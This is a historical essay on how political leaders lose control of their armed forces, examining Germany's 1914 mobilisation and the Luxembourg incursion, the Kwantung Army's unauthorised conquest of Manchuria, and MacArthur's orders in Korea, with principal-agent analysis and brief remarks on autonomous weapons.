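# Political leaders' imperfect control over their own armed forces: seven incidents and a comparison with autonomous weapons

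## How orders pass from a political leader to a unit in the field

In most countries the political leadership decides whether the armed forces fight, and the armed forces carry out the decision. Scholars call this civilian control, or political control where the leader is a monarch or a general. It depends on command and control, which is the authority, procedures and communications that leaders use to direct armed forces and learn what they are doing. Control is never complete, because a government is far from the ship or border post that acts in its name, usually knows less than the people there about what is happening, and must put its wishes into words that others will read under pressure. Leaders therefore sometimes face an unauthorised action, a use of force that they had not approved or had forbidden. Officers have started wars this way, while others have kept a crisis from growing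 by refusing an order or by not firing when they could have.

Political leaders have long had imperfect control over their armed forces, and the debate over autonomous weapons has drawn new attention to the problem. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human decision. Whether they would narrow the gap between what a leader intends and what a unit does depends on what causes that gap. An order from the evening of 1 August 1914 shows most of the causes.

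### One order, 1 August 1914

At 5 p.m. on 1 August 1914, in the Berlin palace, Kaiser Wilhelm II signed the order to mobilise the German forces (Martel, 2014, *The month that changed the world*). The order was short. It directed the army and navy to prepare for war "in accordance with the mobilization plans" and set 2 August as the first day (*The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, translated in German History in Documents and Images). Staff officers had set out everything else in the plans long before.

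Those plans sent most of the army west against France, Russia's ally, and left a weak defensive force facing Russia. They also covered Luxembourg, a small neutral country with useful railways. According to Weapons and Warfare, the 16th Infantry Division was to occupy it as soon as the mobilisation decree went out, and the border rules that bound the five corps on the western frontier did not apply there.

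Then a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky. He reported that the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was offering British neutrality, and a guarantee that France would stay passive, if Germany did not attack France. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff (the body that planned the army's operations), was on his way back to his office when he was called back to the palace. In *Betrachtungen und Erinnerungen*, his account dated November 1914, Moltke describes the mood in the room as joyful. Wilhelm told him that they would now simply deploy the whole army in the east.

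Moltke answered that this was impossible. He said that nobody could improvise the deployment of an army of a million men, which was the product of a full year's work. If the Kaiser insisted, he would have a disorderly heap of armed men without food instead of an army fit to fight. Wilhelm replied that Moltke's uncle, a field marshal who had earlier held the same post, would have given a different answer. They eventually compromised by agreeing that the deployment would run as planned, including on the French border, and that large forces could move east once it was complete. Berlin told London that it gladly accepted the offer but had to carry out the deployment first "for technical reasons".

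According to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*, Wilhelm did forbid the army to march into Luxembourg until he had heard from his cousin, King George V.

By then, or very soon after, German soldiers were in Luxembourg. A history quoted in a Great War Forum thread opened by mattcw (2014) places men of the 69th Infantry Regiment at the Troisvierges railway junction at about 7 p.m. Chronicle.lu gives the following account, based on research by the local author David Heal. A lorry and a staff car drove to the station, where the officer in charge demanded the telegraph and threatened to have the clerk shot. The clerk dropped the telegraph and broke it. When a gendarme asked what the Germans were doing in a country whose neutrality Germany had guaranteed, the officer threatened him too. Other soldiers had torn up at least 100 metres of track when a second officer arrived from Germany with a telegram.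 The first officer read it, told his men to put the rails back, and took them back to Germany.

German troops returned to Luxembourg the next morning, after George V replied that there must be a misunderstanding and the Kaiser told Moltke he could do as he liked. Luxembourg, with an army of fewer than 400 men, did not resist.

Strange History (2014) attributes the unit's crossing to forgetfulness: nobody had told the regiment that the plan was off, and the officer on the spot, Feldmann, was following his orders. The timing allows another explanation. Moltke dates the planned occupation to the first day of mobilisation, which was 2 August. If he is right, the party at Troisvierges was some hours early, whatever the Kaiser did. If the division was to move on the decree itself, the party was on time and the order to halt came late. In either case, no one in the unit was defying orders.

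Historians argue more about what Grey had said in London. HistoryNet repeats the familiar view that he had made no such offer and that the Germans had misread vague words. Harry Young defended the misunderstanding explanation in 1976, partly because Grey and Lichnowsky each wrote later that August that the ambassador had not understood that Grey meant to include Russia in the standstill. In *There Must Be Some Misunderstanding* (1988), Stephen Valone objects that the two men met on 3 and 5 August, so their accounts were hardly independent. Valone thinks Grey wanted a real deal for as long as he doubted that the cabinet would fight. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini also found it hard to believe that Lichnowsky had misheard a direct question over the telephone. In *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War*, Mombauer (2016) quotes Albertini's verdict that Grey's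 blunder was "inexplicable".

Valone probably has the stronger argument. Martel describes Grey telling the French ambassador that same day that Germany seemed willing to leave France alone if France stayed out of a Russo-German war, and that only its alliance with Russia kept France from accepting. It would have been odd for Grey to say this if Lichnowsky had simply imagined the proposal. The proposal may not have mattered much, though. Mombauer argues that Germany's leaders would have preferred Britain to stay neutral but were going to war regardless, so the halt at the Luxembourg border looks more like a few hours' hesitation than a lost chance of peace.

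Moltke's claim that it was "impossible" is also somewhat suspect, because he wrote his account after the campaign in France had failed and he had a reputation to defend. He also conceded to the Kaiser that troops could go east later, so his claim was really that the army could not be turned round that night. He was partly responsible for that. Until 1913 the General Staff had kept a separate plan for a main deployment against Russia. According to 1914-1918-online, Moltke cancelled it, which in effect left Germany unable to fight Russia without fighting France first. Sulmasy and Yoo (2007), in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, ask whether civilian control in the modern United States suffers when officers manage circumstances so that civilians have few options left. They argue that the absence of a coup proves rather little. Wilhelm faced no coup in 1914 and had the undisputed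 right to command, but he had only one plan to choose from.

### What an order can settle in advance

A government's political guidance is what it wants its forces to achieve and avoid, whether it writes this down as orders or leaves it implied. For a few hours, Wilhelm's guidance was to fight Russia and leave France alone. A lieutenant at a railway station can't act on guidance this broad, so armed forces turn it into narrower instructions.

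A standing order stays in force until someone changes it. When the French cabinet agreed to mobilise that same afternoon, it kept a 10-kilometre buffer zone along the frontier under such an order. The text, which Martel quotes, said that no patrol, no reconnaissance and "no element whatsoever" was to go east of the line, on pain of court martial, except in the event of a full-scale attack. The order made it harder for a nervous captain to start the war, or for Germany to claim that one had.

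Rules of engagement are orders that specify when and against whom a unit may use force. They usually contain a condition, such as "if attacked", and somebody has to judge whether it holds. Delegation means giving a subordinate the authority to make such decisions. In advance delegation, the leader does this before the situation arises. The exception in the French order was a small case of advance delegation. The government decided beforehand that a full-scale attack would release its troops, and left it to people at the frontier to recognise one.

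No list of conditions covers everything, so many armies add the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose that subordinates use to judge cases their orders did not foresee. The German army had built a style of command on this, *Auftragstaktik*, in which a superior sets the mission and leaves the method to the subordinate. On 2 August 1914 it called its army commanders to Berlin to go over their missions and the high command's wider intention. *Auftragstaktik* depends on subordinates who can tell what their superior would have wanted, an ability that critics of autonomous weapons think machines lack. People do not always manage this either. *Timeline*, a chronology of the 1914 campaign that records the Berlin meeting, lists events that contributed to failures of command and to the misuse of *Auftragstaktik*.

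### Why leaders delegate at all

Leaders who delegate risk unauthorised action, but for most of history distance forced them to delegate. *Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of territory that soldiers, officials and traders seized without their governments' approval, reports that a message from Saint Petersburg took at least five months to bring back a reply in 1850, when the explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi annexed the Amur Basin to the Russian Empire on his own initiative. A message from London took about four months to bring back a reply in 1852, when Commodore George Lambert set off the Second Anglo-Burmese War. Shortly before his representative in southern Africa conquered Zululand without orders, a British colonial secretary complained, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph."

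The telegraph helped political leaders control distant commanders a great deal, but less than one might expect. Lines were slow to reach the interior of many regions. Leaders in the capital still depended on the commander in the field for reports of events, and he could slant them. He could also ignore the orders they sent back. Thomas Robert Bugeaud, who fought France's war in Algeria, recommended burning instructions to avoid the temptation of reading them.

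Speed is a separate reason, and better communications do not remove it. A ship's captain facing an incoming missile may not have time even to call a minister. Secrecy is another reason. A submarine can give away its position by transmitting, so its crew deliberately spends long periods out of contact. Finally, leaders fear that an enemy will cut their communications or kill them. If a country's forces can do nothing without a signal from the capital, an attack on the capital disarms them, so the obvious safeguard is to tell commanders beforehand what to do if the signals stop. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, expect the same fear to drive automation, because the more a state doubts that it could still retaliate after a nuclear strike, the more attractive it will find autonomous systems, despite their risks.

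### The principal-agent problem

Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for the difficulty of getting someone to act for you when they want different things or know more than you do. The principal is the person who hands over authority, and the agent is the person who receives it. The political scientist Peter Feaver built a theory of civilian control on this idea, with elected leaders as principals and the military as their agent. He borrows the economists' word "shirking" for any departure from what the civilians would have wanted, so even a general who works eighteen hours a day can be shirking if he is more aggressive than they would have wanted. Feaver studies how civilians monitor officers and how officers behave depending on whether they expect to be caught shirking.

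A principal-agent problem arises only when officers (the agents) want something different from the government (the principal) and also know more than it does. Officers who wanted exactly what the government wanted would use their extra knowledge as the government would. If the government knew everything its officers knew, it could spot a departure from its wishes at once and stop or punish it. *How to Kill a Military Career* (Auerswald, Saideman and Tierney, 2006) divides this information gap into hidden information, which is what agents know and the principal does not, and hidden action, which is what agents do without the principal seeing it.

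An officer can want something different from his government without being disloyal. *Inadvertent Expansion* contrasts the view from the capital with the view from the frontier. Ministers have to consider other great powers, neighbouring territories and voters at home, and a threat on a distant border looks abstract to them. The officer is responsible for one stretch of that border and faces the threat directly, so he tends to want to act fast and hard where they want to wait. He may also expect the government to support him whatever he does, which makes him underestimate the risks. He is often right to expect support, because an unauthorised action can present leaders with a fait accompli, which they can only accept or reverse at a loss. By then, resources have been spent that can't be recovered, the public may approve of the action, and leaders have national honour to consider.

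Moltke and the Kaiser fit the model rather well. Moltke was sure that France would fight, so he did not want what Wilhelm wanted, and nobody else in the room seems to have been able to check what Moltke said about the trains.

Governments usually try to control their agents by choosing them carefully, punishing those who disobey and monitoring them all. But they have far more posts to fill than people they can vet thoroughly, and punishing someone who has just won a victory is politically awkward. Monitoring takes two forms, which Auerswald and colleagues borrow from research on the US Congress. "Police patrols" are constant direct inspections, which deter violations well but are expensive. "Fire alarms" rely on someone complaining, which is cheaper, but the violation has already happened by then. That may be acceptable for a budget overrun, but it seems inadequate for a shot fired across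 a border. Auerswald and colleagues therefore expect civilians to prefer patrols when they send troops abroad.

### Always and never

Closer supervision can also keep forces from acting when their leaders want them to, as Feaver explained in *Guarding the Guardians*, his 1992 book on American nuclear weapons. Leaders want their forces always to act when ordered and never to act otherwise. Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. A lock that opens only with a code from the capital stops a rogue officer from using a weapon, but it also stops a loyal one if the capital has been destroyed. Giving officers the code in advance solves that problem but also lets a rogue officer use the weapon.

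Suppose two officers each have a 1% chance of failing to fire on a genuine order and a 1% chance of firing without one, and that their errors are independent. If both must agree before firing, the chance of an unauthorised shot falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance that a genuine order fails roughly doubles, to about 2%. If either can fire alone, the chance of an unauthorised shot is about 2% and the chance that a genuine order fails is 0.01%. Better training or more reliable radios can reduce both risks, but the trade-off still applies to whatever error remains.

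The trade-off between "always" and "never" also applies well below the nuclear level. The French buffer zone leaned towards "never", and it left ground that an attacker could cross unopposed. The German plan for Luxembourg leaned towards "always", since one signature started it and someone had to bring a telegram to stop it. Leaders' preferences also shift depending on what they fear. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of its own generals might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could run them.

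### Five ways the gap opens

"The military got out of control" can describe very different events. Take an imaginary French captain on the 10-kilometre line in August 1914.

The captain might think Paris is giving up good ground and send a patrol across anyway. This is deliberate disobedience, because he understands the order and breaks it. Or some German cavalry might shoot at his post, and he might report a "full-scale attack" and advance, knowing that the cabinet meant something bigger. He has then stretched his guidance, though he can cite its wording in his defense. A more scrupulous captain might see a whole battalion coming and not know whether it counts as a full-scale attack. In that case the wording is ambiguous, and two sensible officers could read it in opposite ways.

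In cases of lost contact, as at Troisvierges, the government changes its mind but the news does not reach the unit, so the unit carries out a cancelled order. The remaining way control fails is misperception under delegated authority. The captain has clear orders and the right to decide whether to fire, but at dusk he mistakes a column of refugees for the German army, so he fires on them without disobeying any order.

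The main reason to keep these categories separate is that they need different remedies. The threat of a court martial may deter disobedience, but it will not stop a man who sincerely believes he is under attack. A better radio fixes lost contact but does not make a defiant general obey. The principal-agent model explains disobedience and stretched guidance well, but it explains little about Troisvierges, where the officer and the Kaiser did not disagree. In practice, the categories can be hard to tell apart. For example, stretched guidance and an honest misreading can look identical from outside, because the difference is in what the officer believed, and usually only he knows that.

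### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

Writers on crises also distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. Horowitz and colleagues define accidental escalation as an escalatory act that the state did not intend, caused by malfunction, human error or incomplete control over its forces. Inadvertent escalation is an intended act that crosses an opponent's red line without the state knowing it. If a missile launches because of a wiring fault, the escalation is accidental. If a government orders a strike on a radar station, unaware that the enemy also relies on it to warn of nuclear attack, the escalation is inadvertent. In the second case, the chain of command worked, but the government didn't know where the enemy's red line was.

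The labels describe the state's intention, so a colonel who plots for months to start a war against his government's wishes produces an accidental escalation, even though he acted deliberately. *Inadvertent Expansion* uses "inadvertent" in its title to describe conquests that the capital had not planned or authorised, which the vocabulary of escalation would class as accidental. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, though they do find historical cases of unintended escalation. A war that a disobedient officer starts on purpose is hard to classify in that count.

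## Manchuria, 1931: officers who started a war their government had forbidden

On 18 September 1931 two staff officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, deliberately started a war that their government had forbidden. They had access to a telegraph throughout, and ministers in Tokyo had heard for weeks that something was coming. By March 1932 the army had conquered the region, which had about 30 million inhabitants, and set up a puppet state there. *The Dilemma of Inadvertent Expansion*, the chapter on Japan and Italy in *Inadvertent Expansion*, describes the conquest almost day by day, and the book includes it in a dataset of unauthorised conquests.

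### The Kwantung Army and its planners

Japan had held a foothold in southern Manchuria since 1905, when it defeated Russia and took over the Russian lease on the Liaodong Peninsula and the South Manchuria Railway. Japan's Kwantung Army guarded both. It had about 10,400 men, under generals who changed every two years. The warlord Zhang Xueliang, who ruled the rest of Manchuria with considerable independence from the Chinese Nationalist government in Nanjing, had about 250,000. In 1928 a Kwantung Army officer had also acted without authority when he arranged the murder of Zhang's father, then an ally of Japan.

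Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji ran operations on the army's staff. He was forty-two, gifted and contemptuous of politicians. After converting to Nichiren Buddhism, he had come to expect an apocalyptic war between Japan and the West. Itagaki Seishirō, a childhood friend, joined him on the staff in 1929. Both thought Japan should occupy Manchuria outright. The prime minister, Wakatsuki Reijirō, and his foreign minister, Shidehara Kijūrō, wanted to keep the existing borders and negotiate.

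The officers wanted Manchuria's coal and ore for a long war, but Shimizu, in *The Manchurian Incident and its Global Impacts*, thinks their main motive was fear of the Soviet Union. In 1929 Zhang had tried to take over a Soviet-run railway in northern Manchuria, and the Red Army had routed him with tanks, aircraft and far better artillery. Soviet bombers could then fly 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres, and Japanese officers calculated that they would soon fly twice as far and be able to reach Japan from the Siberian coast. Ishiwara toured the north and concluded that Japan could hold off a Soviet army only in the mountains near the border. He therefore needed all of Manchuria, including the north, which ministers were most anxious to leave alone.

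The plotters' quarrel with the cabinet went well beyond frontier policy. They also hoped that a foreign crisis would help bring down party government in Japan, according to the *Japan-China Joint History Research Report* (Kitaoka, Kawashima and colleagues, 2011).

With 10,400 men, the army was too small to fight a slow campaign. From July 1929 Ishiwara and Itagaki drew up a series of plans, each of which would set off the next, so that the whole operation would be very hard to stop once it began. They wanted this rigidity, whereas in the German mobilisation of 1914 it was mostly a by-product of moving a million men by rail.

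The officers still needed a pretext. The Kwantung Army was responsible for defending the railway, and *Strategic Disharmony* (Lucas, 1995) reports that the operations division of the General Staff in Tokyo had approved the army's plans to seize Manchuria in "self-defence" if an incident occurred. In May 1931 Ishiwara wrote that the army could, if necessary, create the pretext with a plot and "force the nation to go along".

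### A month of warnings

Word of the plot reached Tokyo before the officers acted. On 18 August one of the emperor's top advisers told an aide that he thought the army was "cooking something up" on the mainland. On 4 September the Foreign Ministry received a telegram from Manchuria about a plot among young officers to attack the Chinese army. A week later Emperor Hirohito summoned the war minister, General Minami Jirō, and questioned him about discipline. Minami assured him that things were under control, and Hirohito told him to be more cautious still. On 15 September the consul general in Mukden, the region's main administrative centre, telegraphed that the Kwantung Army was assembling troops and bringing out munitions, and would probably act soon.

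The War Ministry then sent Major General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu to Manchuria to remind the army of the cabinet's policy and stop any plot. Before he arrived, an accomplice of Itagaki's at army headquarters in Tokyo cabled a warning to Manchuria: "Plot discovered. Tatekawa coming; strike first to avoid implicating him." Ishiwara and Itagaki moved the invasion from 27 September to the evening of the 18th, the day Tatekawa was due.

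Accounts differ on what Tatekawa did that evening. According to *The Dilemma of Inadvertent Expansion*, Itagaki had him taken to a restaurant, where he eventually passed out. According to *Planning for War* (2020), an article on Japan's elite staff officers, he spent the night with a geisha and deliberately arrived late at headquarters so that the plot could go ahead. The second account fits the cable somewhat better, since the accomplice seems to have thought Tatekawa worth protecting. Nobody reprimanded him afterwards. It is also a little odd that the ministry sent a man when a telegraphed order would presumably have arrived the same day.

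### The night of 18 September

At 10.20 p.m. a charge laid by a Kwantung Army lieutenant exploded on the railway just north of Mukden. It did little damage, leaving a gap in the rail that Lucas gives as 31 inches. Other conspirators rushed to the spot, claimed that Chinese soldiers had fired on them, and called for reinforcements. A battalion commander then ordered an attack on the Chinese barracks at Mukden, which held as many as 10,000 men. About 500 Japanese soldiers attacked, with the help of two artillery pieces that had arrived from Japan the week before. The army suffered twenty-four casualties.

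By 1 p.m. the next day it held all of Mukden, and by 3 p.m. it held Changchun, at the northern end of the line.

The barracks fell so easily because Zhang had ordered his troops not to use force in any confrontation with the Japanese. Kitaoka and colleagues write that he kept to this policy after the attack partly because his power rested on his army and he did not want to lose it, and partly because he believed the Japanese government could regain control of its troops. The government in Nanjing at first counted on this too. Their expectation made it easier for the men defying the Japanese government to take one town after another.

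### Why the telegraph did not help

Wakatsuki's cabinet met at 8 a.m. on 19 September, less than ten hours after the explosion, so distance explains very little here.

The Meiji constitution of 1889 explains much of the government's weak control over the army. It placed the army and navy under the emperor, and neither the cabinet nor parliament had authority over them. By tradition, the staff of a field army could also plan and run its operations free of civilian control. The army and navy ministers had to be serving officers, as Lucas explains, so either service could stop a cabinet from forming or bring one down by withholding its minister. Wakatsuki could not command the Kwantung Army himself and could only ask Minami to give it orders.

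The army was also the main source of news from Manchuria. The Foreign Ministry's consulates in the larger cities had few staff and often relied on the army for information. The railway's managers had their own channel to Tokyo, but they sympathised with the officers and slanted their reports the same way.

*The Dilemma of Inadvertent Expansion* treats both the constitution and the control of news as advantages in information, in line with the principal-agent model. That label seems wrong for the constitution. The consul general's telegram of 15 September was accurate and arrived three days before the explosion, so ministers knew enough to act. But they had nobody outside the army to send, and no threat of punishment that officers believed. The army's control of the news probably mattered more after the explosion, when Japanese newspapers accepted its story of a Chinese attack and told their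 readers that the army was acting in self-defence.

Ministers and officers also disagreed about the dangers. The cabinet worried about Zhang's army, the Soviet Union, and economic sanctions, which would have hurt Japan because its foreign trade had averaged about 35% of its national product over the previous decade. On the first morning, Wakatsuki asked Minami how Japan would look to the world if the incident turned out to be the army's own conspiracy. The officers in Manchuria knew little about trade and finance, cared little for foreign opinion, and correctly predicted that the Soviets would stay out.

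### Six months of orders

The cabinet agreed on 19 September to contain the fighting and settle the dispute quickly. Minami passed the order on at 6 p.m., ten hours after the meeting began. Mukden and Changchun had both fallen by then. According to a telegram summarised in the US State Department's *List of Papers*, Japan's vice foreign minister told the American embassy that day that the army had orders to stop all further aggressive operations.

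Two days later the Kwantung Army occupied Jilin, a city about 100 kilometres east of Changchun and well away from the railway. Its agents had first stirred up unrest there, which gave it the pretext of protecting Japanese residents.

The Kwantung Army had asked the Japanese army in Korea for reinforcements four hours after the explosion. The move to Jilin also let it argue that its defences in the south were now too thin. The high command in Tokyo asked the cabinet to let the Korean army cross the border, and the cabinet refused. But the staffs of the two armies had reached an understanding before the incident, and on 21 September the Korean army crossed the Yalu River into China on its own authority. Crossing without the emperor's sanction would ordinarily have meant a court martial, but, as Kitaoka and colleagues recount, the cabinet approved the crossing afterwards and the army let the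 matter drop.

The crossing may have damaged the cabinet's authority more than the explosion did. Ministers could tell themselves that Chinese soldiers had blown up the railway, but the crossing was clearly disobedience, and the cabinet accepted it within days.

On 23 September the cabinet ordered the Kwantung Army to stay out of northern Manchuria, where it most feared a clash with the Soviets. The order had some effect at first. When the army tried the Jilin method in the northern city of Harbin that month, the cabinet stood firm and the troops did not go in. But on 8 October army aircraft bombed Jinzhou in the south-west, where Zhang had set up his headquarters. The American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, told the Japanese ambassador that Shidehara no longer seemed to differ from the army on whether Zhang could return. According to a State Department record, the ambassador did not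 answer. On 12 October Wakatsuki complained to a court secretary that army officials ignored his requests "whenever they find it convenient to do so". On 19 November the army took Qiqihar, in the north.

The cabinet resigned in December. *The Dilemma of Inadvertent Expansion* says it resigned because it had lost the confidence of the imperial court. Kitaoka and colleagues say the cabinet split over a proposed coalition of the two main parties, which was meant to help civilians resist the military.

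The next prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, was more hawkish on Manchuria, but he too tried to regain control. He secretly sent an emissary to China with a proposal that would have left Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty. His ministers and the army objected so strongly that he recalled the emissary in early January. The army took Jinzhou on 3 January and Harbin, which was still off limits, on 5 February. Meanwhile, fighting had broken out in Shanghai. A Japanese army attaché there is said to have engineered the first clashes at Itagaki's request, to draw foreign attention away from Manchuria.

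On 1 March 1932 Manchuria declared independence as Manchukuo. Its head of state was Puyi, the deposed last emperor of China, but the Kwantung Army ran it. The commission sent by the League of Nations to investigate had not yet arrived.

### How going back became dearer than going on

A fait accompli changes the calculation a government has to make. Ministers considering a conquest in advance compare the value of the territory, V, with the losses from taking it, C, plus the expected losses from foreign retaliation, R. Wakatsuki's ministers thought V was smaller than C + R, so they opposed conquering Manchuria.

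Now suppose that the army has already taken the territory. C no longer affects the decision, because the ministers can't recover it. Withdrawing would now expose them to public anger, loss of office and perhaps assassination, and W stands for this harm. Keeping the territory is worth V – R and giving it up is worth –W, so the government does better to keep it if V + W is greater than R. The same ministers can therefore oppose a conquest before it happens and accept it afterwards without changing their minds about the value of the land or the danger abroad.

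In Manchuria the other terms then shifted in the officers' favor too. The expected retaliation shrank week by week. Chinese forces mostly did not fight. The League's first resolution, on 30 September, called for a prompt withdrawal but set no deadline, and in December the Soviet Union offered Japan a non-aggression pact. American and British officials understood within days that the Japanese government had lost control of its army. This probably softened their response, because they hoped Shidehara would prevail and did not want to undermine him.

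Over the same months, withdrawal became more dangerous for the cabinet, both politically and physically. The press and the public backed the army enthusiastically, and the opposition attacked the cabinet as weak. In the election of February 1932, Wakatsuki's party lost 127 seats and its majority. Ultranationalist officers had plotted a coup in March 1931 and plotted another in October, and the October plan included killing Wakatsuki and Shidehara. Ishiwara is believed to have telegraphed that the Kwantung Army would separate from the empire if the government kept interfering. Army headquarters investigated the rumours of secession.

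If this account is right, we should expect a government to still reject a fait accompli when the foreign danger stays high. Italy rejected one at Fiume, an Adriatic port that mutinous Italian soldiers under the poet Gabriele D'Annunzio seized in 1919. The seizure was popular in Italy at first, but Italy's wartime allies refused to accept it. In November 1920 the Italian government signed a treaty that made Fiume a free state.

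This calculation, however, assumes that the army would have obeyed a cabinet that ordered it to withdraw. Until it fell, Wakatsuki's cabinet wanted to contain the conquest, but its orders had little effect. Disobedience therefore explains more of what happened under Wakatsuki than the fait accompli does, though the fait accompli accounts well for the response of Inukai's government, which largely gave in.

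### Which Tokyo did the officers disobey?

The officers arguably defied only part of a divided leadership in Tokyo. Several months before the explosion, section chiefs in the Army Ministry and the General Staff had agreed that Japan should use force if China seriously violated its interests in Manchuria. They wanted about a year to prepare public opinion and thought Ishiwara had moved too early, but they felt bound to back him once he had acted. Someone at headquarters leaked Tatekawa's mission. Minami sympathised with the Kwantung Army even as he relayed the cabinet's orders. *Planning for War* goes further and argues that the army's senior generals gave way quickly because they too wanted Japan to control Manchuria directly, though they disliked subordinates making the decision.

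Some foreigners thought at the time that the whole state was behind the attack. RealClearHistory's *Japan's Conquest of Manchuria* (2016) describes a telegram of 22 September in which the American minister to China called it an act of aggression by Japan, long planned and systematically carried out, and found no sign of "minor and irresponsible officials". He was right about the planning, but a plan that two staff officers had spent two years perfecting would look just as systematic from outside, so the smoothness of the operation is weak evidence of who ordered it. A few days later, Neville (1931) was more careful in *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*, writing of the aims of "the Japanese, or at least of those in control in Manchuria".

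The approval that Lucas mentions does not settle the question either. The General Staff had approved a plan for responding to an incident, which does not mean it had agreed to stage one.

Kitaoka and colleagues find that even the more radical men in the high command did not want to seize Manchuria outright. Most of the hawkish middle-ranking officers hoped for a friendlier warlord in Zhang's place. Ishiwara had to give up annexation and settle for a nominally independent state, which also met with little enthusiasm at first. The Kwantung Army went north even though, as Shimizu notes, the War Ministry, the General Staff and the cabinet still insisted in late 1931 on confining the new regime to the south.

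Despite this objection, the war can still be called unauthorised, at least as regards the cabinet and the full extent of the conquest. But the plotters had friends in the very offices whose job was to restrain them, so it is misleading to picture a frontier army defying a capital that was trying to stop it. The plotters had also gone behind the backs of their own commanders. *Planning for War* says that the generals in Manchuria learned of the railway plot only after the event. Inukai saw the problem in much the same way. In a letter of February 1932 he blamed middle-ranking officers who had combined to make their superiors acquiesce, and he feared others would conclude that headquarters would always approve what they had already done. In May, young army and navy officers killed him in his residence.

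### What other officers learned

Ishiwara received the Order of the Golden Kite and became a full colonel ahead of most of his classmates. Itagaki rose to general and served as war minister. Japanese officers in the 1930s could see that two men had started a forbidden war and prospered. Itagaki died as a convicted war criminal, but not until after 1945.

In May 1935 Sakai Takashi was chief of staff of the China Garrison Army, a smaller Japanese force around Beijing and Tianjin. He took advantage of his commander's absence to demand, on his own authority, that the Chinese government withdraw its troops and party organisations from Hebei, the surrounding province. His superiors were briefly perplexed, then approved the demands. He too was promoted, to major general. Shigemitsu Mamoru, a Japanese diplomat, wrote in his diary that the officers in Tianjin wanted action because they wanted promotions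 like those of their colleagues in Manchuria.

The high command could not keep the Kwantung Army out of northern China by ordering it to stay out, so in May 1936 it tripled the China Garrison Army to about 5,800 men and made that force responsible for the area. It did not tell the Chinese that it was trying to restrain its own troops, and it could hardly have done so. The Chinese saw a Japanese build-up near Beijing, including a new garrison at Fengtai, and naturally concluded that Japan was preparing to advance further.

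On the night of 7 July 1937, a Japanese company from Fengtai came under fire during an exercise near the Marco Polo Bridge, outside Beijing. By morning its regimental commander, Mutaguchi Ren'ya, had ordered his men to engage the Chinese troops nearby. *Planning for War* holds that Mutaguchi engineered the incident. Most Japanese historians think the first shots were unplanned, according to Kitaoka and colleagues, while many Chinese historians believe the Japanese army arranged them.

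Ishiwara was by now head of operations at the General Staff, and he wanted peace with China while Japan built up its industry for a war with the Soviet Union. On 8 July he sent the garrison an order, in his chief's name, to avoid advancing further or using force. The local commanders agreed a ceasefire on 11 July. This time ministers also contributed to the escalation. That same day Prime Minister Konoe Fumimaro's cabinet announced that it would send more troops, because Konoe expected a show of force to make the Chinese yield. Ten days later the garrison itself advised caution about reinforcements. After further clashes the cabinet approved a large deployment, and an eight-year war followed. Ishiwara had failed to persuade his opponents to avoid escalation, and he then lost his post.

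That war therefore can't be blamed only on officers copying Ishiwara. But *Planning for War* goes too far in claiming that unauthorized action by subordinates almost disappeared after July 1937 and that the men at the top made the decisions from then on. Tobe, in *The Sino-Japanese War's Expansion and the Japanese Army, July 1937-October 1938*, describes how headquarters tried to halt the advance from Shanghai that autumn by setting a line that the field armies were not to pass. The troops treated the line as a target, reached it and kept pursuing the retreating Chinese. On 1 December headquarters ordered them to take Nanjing, which one of the armies had been set on attacking for weeks.

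## Korea, 1950: a theatre commander who stretched his instructions

Thirteen years later, American troops in Korea also had a line they were not supposed to cross. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded them, moved it north on 17 October 1950 and abolished it a week later. He did both in written orders that his superiors in Washington read. When they asked him to explain, he replied by quoting their own instructions.

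North Korea had invaded South Korea in June. From Tokyo, MacArthur led the United Nations forces defending the South, most of them American and South Korean. He took orders from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American services, who worked under the secretary of defense and President Harry Truman. On 15 September he landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean army. By the end of the month that army had collapsed and his forces held almost all of South Korea. His superiors in Washington then had to decide how far he should go into North Korea, which borders both China and the Soviet Union.

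### Two messages, two days apart

On 27 September the Joint Chiefs sent MacArthur a directive that Truman had approved. Korean War Online's *Crossing the Parallel*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, prints long extracts from it. The Chiefs gave him the objective of destroying the North Korean armed forces. He could cross the 38th parallel, the border between the two Koreas, to do it, provided that neither China nor the Soviet Union had sent major forces into North Korea, announced that it would, or threatened to oppose him there.

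The Chiefs also set limits near the northern borders. "Under no circumstances" were his forces to cross into China or the Soviet Union, and "as a matter of policy" he was to use only Korean ground troops in the provinces next to the Soviet Union and in "the area along the Manchurian border". The second prohibition is softer than the first, and the Chiefs didn't say how wide the area was. They added that the instructions might need modification.

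MacArthur supplied a width himself in the plan he sent to Washington the next day. Non-Korean troops would stop at a line across the narrow waist of North Korea, from Chongju on the west coast to Hungnam on the east. Truman, the Chiefs and the new secretary of defense, George Marshall, all approved the plan on 29 September, so for a short time they and MacArthur agreed on what the directive meant.

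Marshall sent MacArthur a personal message that same day. He had read that the American field commander, General Walton Walker, planned to halt at the parallel to regroup. Marshall explained that a halt might force the United Nations to vote on whether to cross, and that its members would prefer to learn that MacArthur had "found it militarily necessary". He wanted MacArthur "to feel unhampered tactically and strategically to proceed north". MacArthur answered that he regarded all of Korea as open to his operations until the enemy surrendered. When he proposed to announce this, the Chiefs told him to keep quiet and "let action determine the matter".

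According to *The Conflict Almost Won*, a chapter of the Joint Chiefs' official history, Marshall meant only to get MacArthur across the parallel as quietly and quickly as possible. This is very likely right, since the message was about the parallel and did not mention the Chinese border. But "strategically" was a broader word than that purpose required, and Marshall did not repeat the limit the Chiefs had set two days earlier. The historian D. Clayton James, speaking at a naval history colloquium published as *A New Equation* (Ramsdell, Marolda and colleagues, 1990), described Marshall's wording as "words that you should never send to MacArthur".

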